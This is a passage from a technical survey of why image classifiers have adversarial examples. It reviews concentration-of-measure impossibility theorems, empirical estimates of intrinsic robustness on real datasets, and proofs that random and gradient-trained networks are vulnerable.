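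No theorem that holds for every classifier could give a much smaller bound on the number of changed values. Dai and Gifford consider a classifier that adds up all the values and checks whether the total is below half of its maximum. For about half of random images of CIFAR-10 size, the total differs from that threshold by more than 10. Changing one value moves the total by at most 1, so these images need at least 11 changes. This number also grows like √N.

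Because the theorem is so general, photographs have almost no weight in its count of images. Noisy images vastly outnumber clean ones, so in nearly all the storable images where a person would recognise a parachute, the parachute is only just visible. The theorem is correct about these images, but it implies nothing about a clear photograph.

The theorems differ in what they count as an adversarial example, and so in which classifiers they cover.

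| Theorem | Inputs | Definition | Perfect classifiers | Human vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | points on a sphere | error region | no | not about pictures |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any concentrated space | error region | no | only if people make mistakes |
| Dohmatob | classes that meet the transport condition | corrupted instance | no | only if people make mistakes |
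| Fawzi and colleagues | output of a smooth generator | prediction change | yes | yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | classes with bounded density in the cube | corrupted instance | yes | yes |
| Tyukin and colleagues | classes with locally bounded density | prediction change | yes | yes, if other labels surround the class |
| Dai and Gifford | all storable images | prediction change | yes | yes |

### People are classifiers too

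A person who names what is in a picture is a classifier in the sense of these theorems. In Dai and Gifford's construction, a person sits in a room with a screen and gives each picture one label or none, and a computer stores the answers so that the same picture always gets the same label. If at least half of all possible images look like static and get no label, the labelled images together form an interesting class, so a small change can turn almost any of them into an image that gets no label.

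Adversarial examples were puzzling because networks change their labels when people do not. A theorem that applies equally to networks and people can't explain that difference. If the theorem's assumptions hold for real pictures, a network that changes its label within the stated distance may be right to do so.

If photographs of cats filled the cube almost evenly, nearly all of them would be within l2 distance 1 of an image that people do not call a cat. A change of that length could shift each value by less than one brightness level if spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, or turn a single colour value fully on. Neither change would stop anyone from seeing the cat, so photographs of cats cannot fill the cube almost evenly.

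Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that either small changes can fool people on any task, or a smooth generator with a high-dimensional input is the wrong model of natural images. Their theorem about pairs of classifiers illustrates the first option. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, most images have a single change that flips both labels, and the guaranteed share of such images is only 2δ lower than for one classifier. Suppose one classifier is a person and the other is a network that agrees with the person on 95% of images. As long as no label covers more than 45% of images, a change of size at most 3L flips both labels for at least 88% of them. Most researchers would not call the result an adversarial example, because the person no longer sees the original class either.

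The theorems that require mistakes seem to avoid this difficulty when people's own judgement defines the truth, because people then make no mistakes. But the true label could also be whatever was in front of the camera, and people sometimes misread photographs. In the Gaussian example, if someone misread one picture in a million, 99% of pictures would be within a distance of 7.1 of a misread one.

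These theorems also give only upper limits on the distance to an adversarial example, and real networks fail at much smaller distances. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with 100 inputs to CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the generated images can be given a different label by a change no larger than 10% of a typical image's norm. For two ordinary networks, a change of about 0.02% was enough for a quarter of the images, and for an adversarially trained network, about 0.2%. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one, although the true limit may be lower because their estimate of the generator's smoothness was cautious.

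Dohmatob suggests that the usual rules may give the attacker too much freedom by allowing any change below a given size. Dai and Gifford go further and question whether robustness to every small change is desirable. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, their bound allows 366 changed pixels, less than 1% of the total. That is enough to draw a thin outline of a parachute on a field of static, and a vision system that works like ours should then change its label.

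## Do natural images meet the conditions of the impossibility theorems?

Natural images mostly do not meet the conditions. The theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable need inputs that are spread out in some sense, but photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube of possible pixel values. Estimates from real datasets also suggest that a classifier could make a realistic number of errors and still be robust on most images. Trained networks are much less robust than these estimates suggest is possible.

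### Localised distributions

A distribution over n-dimensional inputs is localised if some set holds at least 1 − b of its probability but has volume at most C·exp(−an), where a is positive. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) calls such distributions "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues renamed them "localised" to prevent confusion with concentration of measure, a different property.

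If a class lies entirely in a set of volume exp(−an), its density must reach at least exp(an) somewhere. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues multiplies the maximum density U by exp(−πε²), so with U = exp(an) it guarantees nothing until ε is close to √(an/π). This distance and the cube's diagonal both grow like √n, so their ratio stays the same however many pixels the image has.

Once a exceeds π/4, or about 0.79, the bound is informative only for perturbations larger than half the diagonal, which are large enough to turn any picture plain grey.

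Some theorems can still apply to localised data, however. If every value in an input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, nearly all the probability lies in a tiny volume. But distances shrink too, so if 1% of inputs are errors, 99% of inputs lie within 0.047 of an error. Theorems about the neighbourhood of the errors therefore need to be checked separately.

### When a robust classifier exists

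Pal and colleagues prove that some localisation is necessary for robustness. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 and assume that every input is at least ε from the ball's surface. If a classifier's adversarial risk at distance ε is at most δ, then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of that class's decision region.

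Let S be the set of points in the decision region that are farther than ε from any other label. Thickening S by ε keeps it inside the region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a minimum volume for a thickened set, then implies that S has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. For ε = 0.03 and n = 3,072, this fraction is less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

This condition is easier to meet than it looks, because inputs that are all at least ε from the surface of the ball lie in a smaller ball with (1 − ε)ⁿ of the original volume. The theorem adds information only when the decision region is much smaller than the whole ball. Pal and colleagues give the example of data with 95% dogs and 5% cats, where a classifier that always outputs "dog" has an adversarial risk of 5% at any distance.

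Localisation isn't sufficient either, because all the classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with adversarial risk of at most δ + γ then exists. It gives label k to every point within ε of the part of Sₖ that is more than 2ε from the other classes' sets, and these neighbourhoods cannot overlap.

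In one example, inputs have values between −1 and 1, and each class fills a thin slab around a flat subspace. The first value is almost zero in one class, and the second value is almost zero in the other. If the slabs are 0.001 thick, some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most 2.05% at ε = 0.01, in any dimension. The risk is low because an input from the first class is vulnerable only if its second value is also close to zero.

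That distance is tiny, though. The usual CIFAR-10 limit allows an l2 change of about 3.5 in this larger cube, which is enough to rewrite both values completely. Classes that vary in fewer directions can withstand much larger changes. For example, one class might vary only in the first 100 values and the other only in the next 100, with all other values zero. A classifier can then compare the lengths of the two blocks, and an attacker has to move a typical input by about 4.1 to change its label.

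Pal and colleagues also constructed a classifier for data on low-dimensional subspaces. It approximates an input by a combination of a few training images and labels it by a vote among those images. They prove that the label stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, and that this polyhedron may extend far in some directions. On MNIST images scaled to length 1, they compared the classifier with a network protected by randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Changes of length 0.4 inside the polyhedra pushed the smoothed network's accuracy below chance but could not change the new classifier's label. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not have this subspace structure.

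### Measuring concentration in real datasets

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how close real images must be to a classifier's errors. Among sets containing at least a share α of the images, they looked for the one whose ε-neighbourhood contains the fewest images. Under the error-region definition, the share of images in that neighbourhood is the lowest adversarial risk possible for any classifier with an error rate of at least α.

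Because nobody knows the true distribution of images or can search every set, Mahloujifar and colleagues used the dataset's images as a sample and searched only simple shapes. For l-infinity distance, they grouped the most tightly packed images into clusters, covered each cluster with a box, and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They proved that the best such set approaches the true optimum as the number of boxes grows, provided the sample grows fast enough, but their search method is not guaranteed to find the best set.

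Apart from sampling error, this approach can only overestimate the lowest possible risk, because a set with lower risk may exist. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better sets by using half-spaces, which are the slowest-growing sets for the normal distribution. They looked for directions in which images vary a lot relative to how far an attacker can move them.

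Overall brightness shows why this works. If a classifier errs on the darkest 5% of images, an attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can lower the average brightness by no more than that, so only images already almost as dark as the darkest 5% are vulnerable. Photographs differ widely in average brightness, whereas images made of independent random values hardly differ.

The table compares the two sets of estimates. The error sets contain about 1% of MNIST images and 5% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images.

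| Dataset | l-infinity limit | Lowest risk found with boxes | Lowest risk found with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Prescott and colleagues also tested the method on 30,000 points from a normal distribution in 784 dimensions, where the exact answer is known from theory. If a set has probability 50%, its neighbourhood within distance 1 has probability at least 84.13%, and they estimated this minimum as 84.18%. Every set the box method found had a neighbourhood that contained all the points.

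Trained networks do far worse than these limits. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with networks that Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially in 2018. The CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 12.7% and an adversarial risk of 53%, while an error set of about the same size had a neighbourhood with a measure of only 29%. On MNIST, the network's risk was 10.7%, close to the limit of 8.3% that Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated but far above the half-space estimate of 1.8%.

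Concentration therefore does not force today's level of vulnerability on these two datasets, but it may not be possible to train a classifier whose errors form such a slow-growing set. Zhang and Evans (2021) point out in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the estimates ignore the labels. If two classes form two normal distributions side by side, the slowest-growing set of errors lies at the far end of one class, where inputs are easiest to label and no sensible learning method would get them wrong.

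They therefore required the errors to fall on images that people find ambiguous. They measured ambiguity using CIFAR-10H, which contains many people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's uncertainty score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone agreed on a different label. The average score across all test images was below 0.1, but it was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that the most robust networks misclassified.

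Zhang and Evans required the errors to average at least 0.17. With an error rate of 8% and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the highest robust accuracy they found was about 82%, down from 90% without that requirement. The best network at the time achieved 66%. The 82% also comes from a heuristic search, so the true maximum may be higher.

Ambiguous images are also too rare to account for most of the vulnerability. When Zhang and Evans let one adversarially trained network skip the most ambiguous 2% of test images, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

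### How far apart the classes are

Another way to show that a robust classifier exists is to measure the gaps between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that, for such data, some classifier is perfectly accurate and keeps the same label for each input when that input is changed by less than r.

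The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. If an input moves by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from all the others. These distances change by no more than the input moves, so the scores can't change sharply.

Yang and colleagues measured l-infinity distances between training images in four datasets. These included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes of ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The team left out a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

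| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes | Same, with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

In all four datasets, images from different classes are more than twice the attack limit apart. A classifier therefore exists that is perfectly robust on the CIFAR-10 training images to changes of up to 0.106, or 27 brightness levels, which is more than three times the usual attack limit.

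The result covers only the images in the dataset. Yang and colleagues note that the full classes could contain closer pairs, although these must be rare, since the test images were also far from training images of other classes. A more serious limitation is that images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different random labels are also more than twice the attack limit apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists even for meaningless labels. Any two different photographs are likely to differ strongly in at least one of 3,072 values, so a gap between sampled images is weak evidence about the classes they came from.

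Neural networks can represent such classifiers, at least for a finite set of images. Yang and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 with the test images included, and it classified 99.99% of those test images correctly under attack. None of their CIFAR-10 networks trained without the test images exceeded 50% accuracy under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples, there are tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists but no learning method can reliably find one.

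### The same images at several resolutions

Comparing the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with larger photographs changes the subject matter as well as the dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking the same images to several sizes. They used VegSeed (4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes), and ResynthDB (17,411 AI-generated pictures, classified by which of ten generators made them).

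To measure localisation, they fitted a box around the images of each class, with its sides along the class's principal components, the perpendicular directions that best capture how the images vary. They then calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n,

which plays the role of a. A box has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so they flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed the originals to obtain at least 30,000 images per class. Even so, they could go no further than 96 × 96 pixels, or 27,648 values.

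The average λ across classes rose with every increase in image size. For VegSeed it was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. All these averages exceed π/4, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for a typical class until the attacker is allowed changes large enough to turn every image grey.

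The increase in λ is probably somewhat exaggerated. When images barely outnumber dimensions, a sample looks much flatter in some directions than the distribution it came from. For 30,000 independent images from a normal distribution, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at the largest size and almost nothing at the smallest. The images here are altered copies of a few hundred originals, so they are not independent, and the effect could be larger.

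Much of the localisation is also shared by all classes. For the whole VegSeed dataset, λ rose from 0.43 to 2.31. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and more so at higher resolution, whatever the picture shows. The classes were more localised than their datasets, and the difference grew with image size, but this does not show that the classes are far apart from each other.

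For the attacks, they used images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, or 12,288 to 480,000 values per image. They used four network designs with ordinary training and with three defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and noise removal from the input. They trained and tested each of the 192 networks at a single image size. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest change that would cause an error, and they recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to cause errors on 90% of these images.

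This number fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB between the smallest and largest images, taking the most robust network at each image size. The table shows it converted into a typical change per value, in brightness levels, and a total l2 distance.

| Dataset | Levels per value, 64 × 64 | Levels per value, 400 × 400 | l2 distance, 64 × 64 | l2 distance, 400 × 400 |
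|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks on larger images thus became less visible. The total distance rose, but by much less than the diagonal of the cube, which grew by a factor of 6.25. The exceptions were two of the ordinary networks on ResynthDB, for which the total distance fell from about 0.3 to 0.2 or less.

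Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label became easier too. On VegSeed, they needed a mean squared change 3.8 times that of an unrestricted attack at the smallest size and 2.3 times at the largest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change vanishes as the dimension grows, but their theorem also assumes that the density of each class stays bounded. On ResynthDB, the ratio did not fall overall.

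These results count against concentration of measure as a full explanation. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that larger images are more vulnerable only if the density of each class stays bounded. In these datasets the density seems to grow at least exponentially, so the theorem gives no reason to expect vulnerability to increase with image size, yet it did. Concentration could still contribute, since localised classes can be concentrated, as the narrow normal distribution was. Nobody measured the concentration function or the gaps between classes at each size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry combined with the distribution of real images, or the design of neural networks.

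A simple construction favours the second answer. A classifier for 256 × 256 images can average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a network trained on 64 × 64 images made by the same averaging. Averaging never increases the mean squared change per value, so fooling this classifier takes at least as large a change per value as fooling the small network. The classifier would be no more accurate than the small network, but it would not lose robustness as the images grew. On VegSeed, the best network for 256 × 256 images withstood a mean squared change only a ninth as large as the best network for 64 × 64 images did. If the attacks came close to the smallest possible changes, and averaging works about as well as the interpolation that produced the small images, most of that loss of robustness was avoidable.

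## Do random and trained networks have adversarial examples near almost every input?

Networks with random weights have adversarial examples near almost every input, and mathematicians have proved this for many designs. Ordinary trained networks have them too in practice, but the proofs about gradient training cover only two-layer networks and idealised data. These results are about the networks rather than the images, so they can hold even where a robust classifier exists. The gaps between classes in real datasets suggest that such a classifier often does exist.

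For networks with random weights, "almost every" refers first to the draw of the weights, with the input held fixed. An untrained network isn't accurate to begin with, so an attack succeeds if it changes the network's label for the input.

### A random hyperplane

The simplest random classifier has one weight for each of the n input values and labels an input x by the sign of w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Its decision boundary is the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to w, and the distance from x to this boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. If the weights are independent and standard normal, w·x is normal with standard deviation ‖x‖, and ‖w‖ is close to √n. The distance is therefore about ‖x‖/√n times the absolute value of a standard normal variable.

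For n = 3,072, the boundary lies within ‖x‖/√n, or 1.8% of the input's length, for 68% of draws, and within 3.5% for 95%. At ImageNet size, the corresponding distances are 0.26% and 0.51%. If the values in a CIFAR-10 image have a root mean square of 0.5, the boundary is typically about 0.5 away in l2 distance, so an attack that spreads the change evenly alters each value by about two brightness levels.

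The score w·x is a sum of many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. An attacker can choose the sign of each change so that their effects on the score add up, and a small change to every value is then enough to flip the score's sign. The distance from x to the boundary is rarely much less than ‖x‖/√n, and it is below a tenth of that for only 8% of draws.

### Networks that are nearly linear

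A nonlinear network is vulnerable for the same reason if it is nearly linear around the input. Suppose its score at x is at most a in absolute value, its gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient then has length at least 2C/3 throughout that region, so moving a distance of 2a/C along or against it can change the score by at least 4a/3, which flips the sign. If we scale inputs to length √n, a and C are typically constants for a random network, so the attack moves the input only a constant distance.

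Controlling the gradient is the hard part for ReLU networks, because units switch on and off as the input moves. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, solved this for fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. Only a few of the clearly active units switch off during a short move. A random matrix that maps many inputs to few outputs also keeps its strength when only a fixed share of its columns remain, so the gradient cannot become small. Following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, flips the label for nearly all draws of the weights. Averaging over inputs shows that, for any input distribution, a typical random network of this kind is vulnerable on most inputs.

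In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) removed the narrowing condition for two-layer networks. They show that, for inputs of length √n and a smooth activation function, the gradient changes by at most about 1/√n per unit of distance, ignoring constants and logarithms. At CIFAR-10 size, a step of length 2 would then change the gradient by only a few per cent, so a single step in a straight line is enough to find an adversarial example.

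They also point out that for ReLU networks of this kind, the same direction works for different inputs. This direction is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of that unit's effect on the score. The gradient at any input sums over only the active units, which are about half of the total, so in a wide network the gradient is at an angle of about 45 degrees to the full sum.

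*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. If the number of layers instead grows like a power of n, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, so it has no adversarial examples but is also useless.

The theorem's published proof covers only networks far wider than real ones. For one hidden layer, it requires the narrowest layer to exceed the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest, up to constants. If the widest layer has 1,000 units, that power is about 10²⁰¹. The evidence that random networks of ordinary size behave the same way comes from experiments, including some by Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues on deeper networks.

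Earlier proofs also had an upper limit on width, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, showed that these networks are not robust. They prove that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction around x. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the score.

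Their solution for a two-layer network is to split the first weight matrix W into a part that acts on x and a part that acts on directions perpendicular to x. The first part alone determines which units are active at x. The second part is independent of the first, so they can treat it as a fresh random draw when they calculate what happens along the gradient. This works for almost any activation function, but the scale of the input can matter. If units respond only to inputs above 1 and x is very short, every unit is off and a small change to x doesn't affect the output.

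### Convolutional networks

Units at different positions in a convolutional layer share the same weights, so the layer has much less randomness than a fully connected one of the same size. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) deals with this by applying concentration of measure to rotations.

An input to such a layer has a list of channel values, such as red, green and blue, at each position. Applying the same rotation to every list gives an input of the same length, and all the possible rotations together give a family of inputs. Suppose the activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−t) = −σ(t), and the number of channels is even. Then the family contains the negative of each of its members, and the negative gets the opposite score. At least half of the family therefore has a score of zero or more, and at least half has a score of zero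 or less. By concentration, nearly every member is close to both halves. Rotating the inputs doesn't change the distribution of the random first layer, so x is as likely to be close to a change of sign as a randomly chosen member of the family.

The argument applies to networks of any width and depth, and Daniely adds a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth. It proves that adversarial examples exist but doesn't show how to find them. The bound depends on the number of channels, not the number of pixels. A fully connected network counts as having one position with 3,072 channels, and for odd activations the theorem then guarantees that, for 95% of draws, the output changes sign within a distance of 20% of the input's length. A colour photograph has only three channels, too few for the bound to be useful.

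Daniely and Mehalel's theorem about a single gradient step, described earlier, recovers the scale ‖x‖/√n, where n is the number of values in the input. The proof relies mainly on a bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. Convolution acts separately on patterns of different spatial frequency, so Daniely and Mehalel can split the layer's large matrix into small blocks and apply standard results on random matrices to each.

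The proof requires a smooth activation function, a fixed number of layers and limits on how the number of channels changes from layer to layer. Every layer, including the input, must also have enough channels relative to the logarithm of the number of positions. An ordinary image network goes from three colour channels to dozens in its first layer, so it probably doesn't meet these conditions.

A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that training often does not remove the weakness that random networks start with. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after scaling each image to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√n = 1. For most of 1,000 images, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original.

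### Four possible causes

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known learning method produces vulnerable classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Researchers have not yet found the right method.

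Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argue against the second explanation by showing that robust learning needs little data when there are few candidate classifiers. If one of N candidates is known to be robust, the number of examples needed to find an almost equally robust one grows only like log N, so squaring the number of candidates doubles the data. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described a task where one example is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning takes at least about √n. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's method needs at most about n examples for this task. The log N bound is weak if the set of candidates is vast, however, so it does not conflict with the tasks mentioned earlier for which no learning method reliably finds the robust classifier.

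In support of the third explanation, they construct a task on which robust learning needs little data but is computationally hard. The inputs look normally distributed except in a few secret directions, where the two classes are far apart. The classes are hard to detect there because many of their averages match those of a normal distribution. A simple linear rule also separates the classes, but small changes to the input defeat it.

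The hardness proof applies to algorithms that use the data only by querying averages, each returned with a small error. These include most standard learning methods, such as stochastic gradient descent. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension to find a robust classifier. This proves that the third explanation is possible, but not that it applies to photographs, because nothing suggests that the features people use to recognise a cat are hidden in this way.

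### When training favours a fragile network

In some tasks, the training method causes the vulnerability, because a robust network is easy to construct but gradient training reaches a fragile one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove this for two-layer ReLU networks with two labels in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Their proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a standard loss function that keeps decreasing as the scores grow.

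Once such a network fits its training data, further training changes the relative sizes of its weights in a predictable way. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky shows that, after rescaling, the weights approach a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖², subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ is the list of all weights, f is the network's score and yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the label. Training therefore tends towards networks that fit the data with small weights.

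An example shows how small weights can make a network fragile. Take 1,000 training inputs at right angles to one another, each with 3,072 values and a length of 55.4, with half of them in each class. Each of these two networks gives every example a score of exactly 1 or −1:

- The first network has one hidden unit for each example, which switches on only near that example. Changing the label of any example takes an l2 change of more than 13.8. Even after optimal rescaling, the squares of its weights add up to about 2,000.
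- The second network adds up all the training inputs, each with the sign of its label, and measures how far an input points in the direction of the sum. This takes two hidden units, and the squares of the weights add up to only 2.3. A change of 1.75 is enough to reach the boundary from any example.

The first network is the robust construction that Vardi and colleagues use. They prove that, if the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and both labels are common, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions has the same weakness as the second network, in that adding or subtracting a multiple of the signed sum flips the predicted label of every training example. With m examples, this change has length at most a constant times √(n/m), while the inputs have length √n. The change depends only on the training data, so it works for every two-layer network that this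 training could reach, whatever its width.

In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that satisfy these constraints also maximise the smallest distance from a training example to the boundary, but in a network with hidden units, small weights do not imply large distances.

The theorem applies only when there are few examples relative to the input dimension n. If the inputs are random points on a sphere, there must be far fewer than √n of them, and √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. In experiments, the same change also flipped almost all labels in datasets with many more than n examples, but the theorem does not explain this.

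Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, allow large training sets and study fresh test inputs. Their inputs form clusters around k centres nearly at right angles to each other, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. With slightly more than k training examples, gradient flow reaches a network that labels new inputs accurately. A change much smaller than √n can still flip the network's label for a typical test input, although another two-layer network would withstand changes proportional to √n.

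The conditions are again restrictive at the size of real images. If each value has random noise with standard deviation 1, comparable to the size of the values, the theorem does not cover even two clusters at CIFAR-10 or ImageNet size. If the noise has a total length of only about 1, the theorem covers up to nine clusters at CIFAR-10 size. Photographs of one class also vary far more than a single tight cluster does.

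*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that when cluster centres are exactly at right angles, gradient descent drives each hidden unit's weights towards an average of the centres, although separate units could detect separate clusters. This makes the network vulnerable, because moving an input against the average affects many features at once.

Using too few features can also make a network fragile. A study by Xu, Lu and colleagues, announced by the University of Iowa (2026), attributes adversarial examples to "feature compression", in which a trained network effectively relies on a small subset of the meaningful features. Suppose two classes differ by 0.2 in each of 3,072 values. A classifier that adds up all the values and one that adds up only 30 of them can both be perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, but the first withstands l2 changes of up to 5.5 and the second only up to 0.55.

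### Directions the data never use

Gradient descent changes the weights of a first-layer unit only by adding multiples of training inputs. If the training inputs lie in a subspace, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to that subspace keeps its initial random value. For example, if the border pixels are black (zero) in every training image, the weights on them never change. The trained network still responds to those pixels through their random initial weights, and an attacker can exploit this by brightening them.

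*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples when the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Starting with smaller initial weights reduces the effect. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually remove the random part of the weights because gradient steps never restore it. Neither remedy addresses the weakness that Vardi and colleagues found, because the change they make to the input is a combination of training inputs and lies inside the subspace.

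### What networks confidently recognise

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine how far a network's idea of a class extends beyond real images. For each class, they consider all inputs that the network assigns to it with a confidence above 0.9. They sample this set by starting from random noise and changing the image until the confidence passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

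(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If all the variance lies in one direction the ratio is 1, and if it is equal in all n directions the ratio is n.

The ratio is about 10 for photographs of one CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the confident set of an ordinary network, where most samples look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a set that fills so much of the cube must come close to every image.

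They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks by comparing the participation ratio with robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attacks of up to 8/255 in l-infinity distance. An ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images had 0% robust accuracy, so every test image was vulnerable or already misclassified. One of the most robust networks reached 71.1%, so its adversarial risk is at least 28.9%, and could be higher because better attacks might succeed on other images. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250. In the few classes with the lowest ratios, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

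The problem also occurs in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text rather than to sort images into a fixed list of classes. Its ratios were above 135,000 out of 150,528 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The ratio was about the same for a meaningless string of letters, so noise images can match nonsense as strongly as a real description.

The correlation is informative, but a set can have a high participation ratio without filling the cube, since even a tiny ball has the maximum ratio. Because the scores are continuous, the confident set is open, so its ordinary dimension is 3,072 for every CIFAR-10 network in the study, as long as the set is not empty. Salvatore and colleagues support their argument with a formula for the distance from a random image to an ellipsoid, but their ellipsoids are large, with radii between 6 and 30 in a cube whose half-diagonal is 27.7. With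 a typical radius of 1, the same formula gives an expected squared distance of about 468 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, only slightly less than the 509 for a 20-dimensional one.

The sampling method may also explain part of the correlation. If a network is so vulnerable that a slight change to noise produces high confidence, the samples are still almost pure noise, which already has a ratio close to 3,072. Robust networks also tend to be less confident, with 60–70% confidence on test images they label correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 selects images that are unusually extreme for them.

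The distances themselves are more direct evidence. The squared distance from random noise to a confident example of a class was close to zero for the networks with the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest, slightly more than the typical 512 between two random noise images. Salvatore and colleagues report that the distance from noise is also a good predictor of the distance from photographs.

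### Network size

In a fixed architecture, the number of layers and the number of units in each stay the same. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove that for some tasks, no ReLU network with a fixed architecture can be both accurate and stable once there are enough data. For any ε, however small, they construct labelling rules and distributions of inputs with the following properties, which hold with high probability over the draw of the training and validation data:

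- Some network with the chosen architecture labels all of these inputs correctly.
- For every network with that architecture, however trained, there is a single change smaller than ε, affecting at most two values, that makes its output wrong at q or more of these inputs.
- A network with a different architecture is correct at all of these inputs and throughout a small box around each one.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that changing the training method, including using adversarial training, cannot solve the problem while the architecture stays fixed. This is true for the tasks they construct, but they do not show that it is true for recognising photographs.

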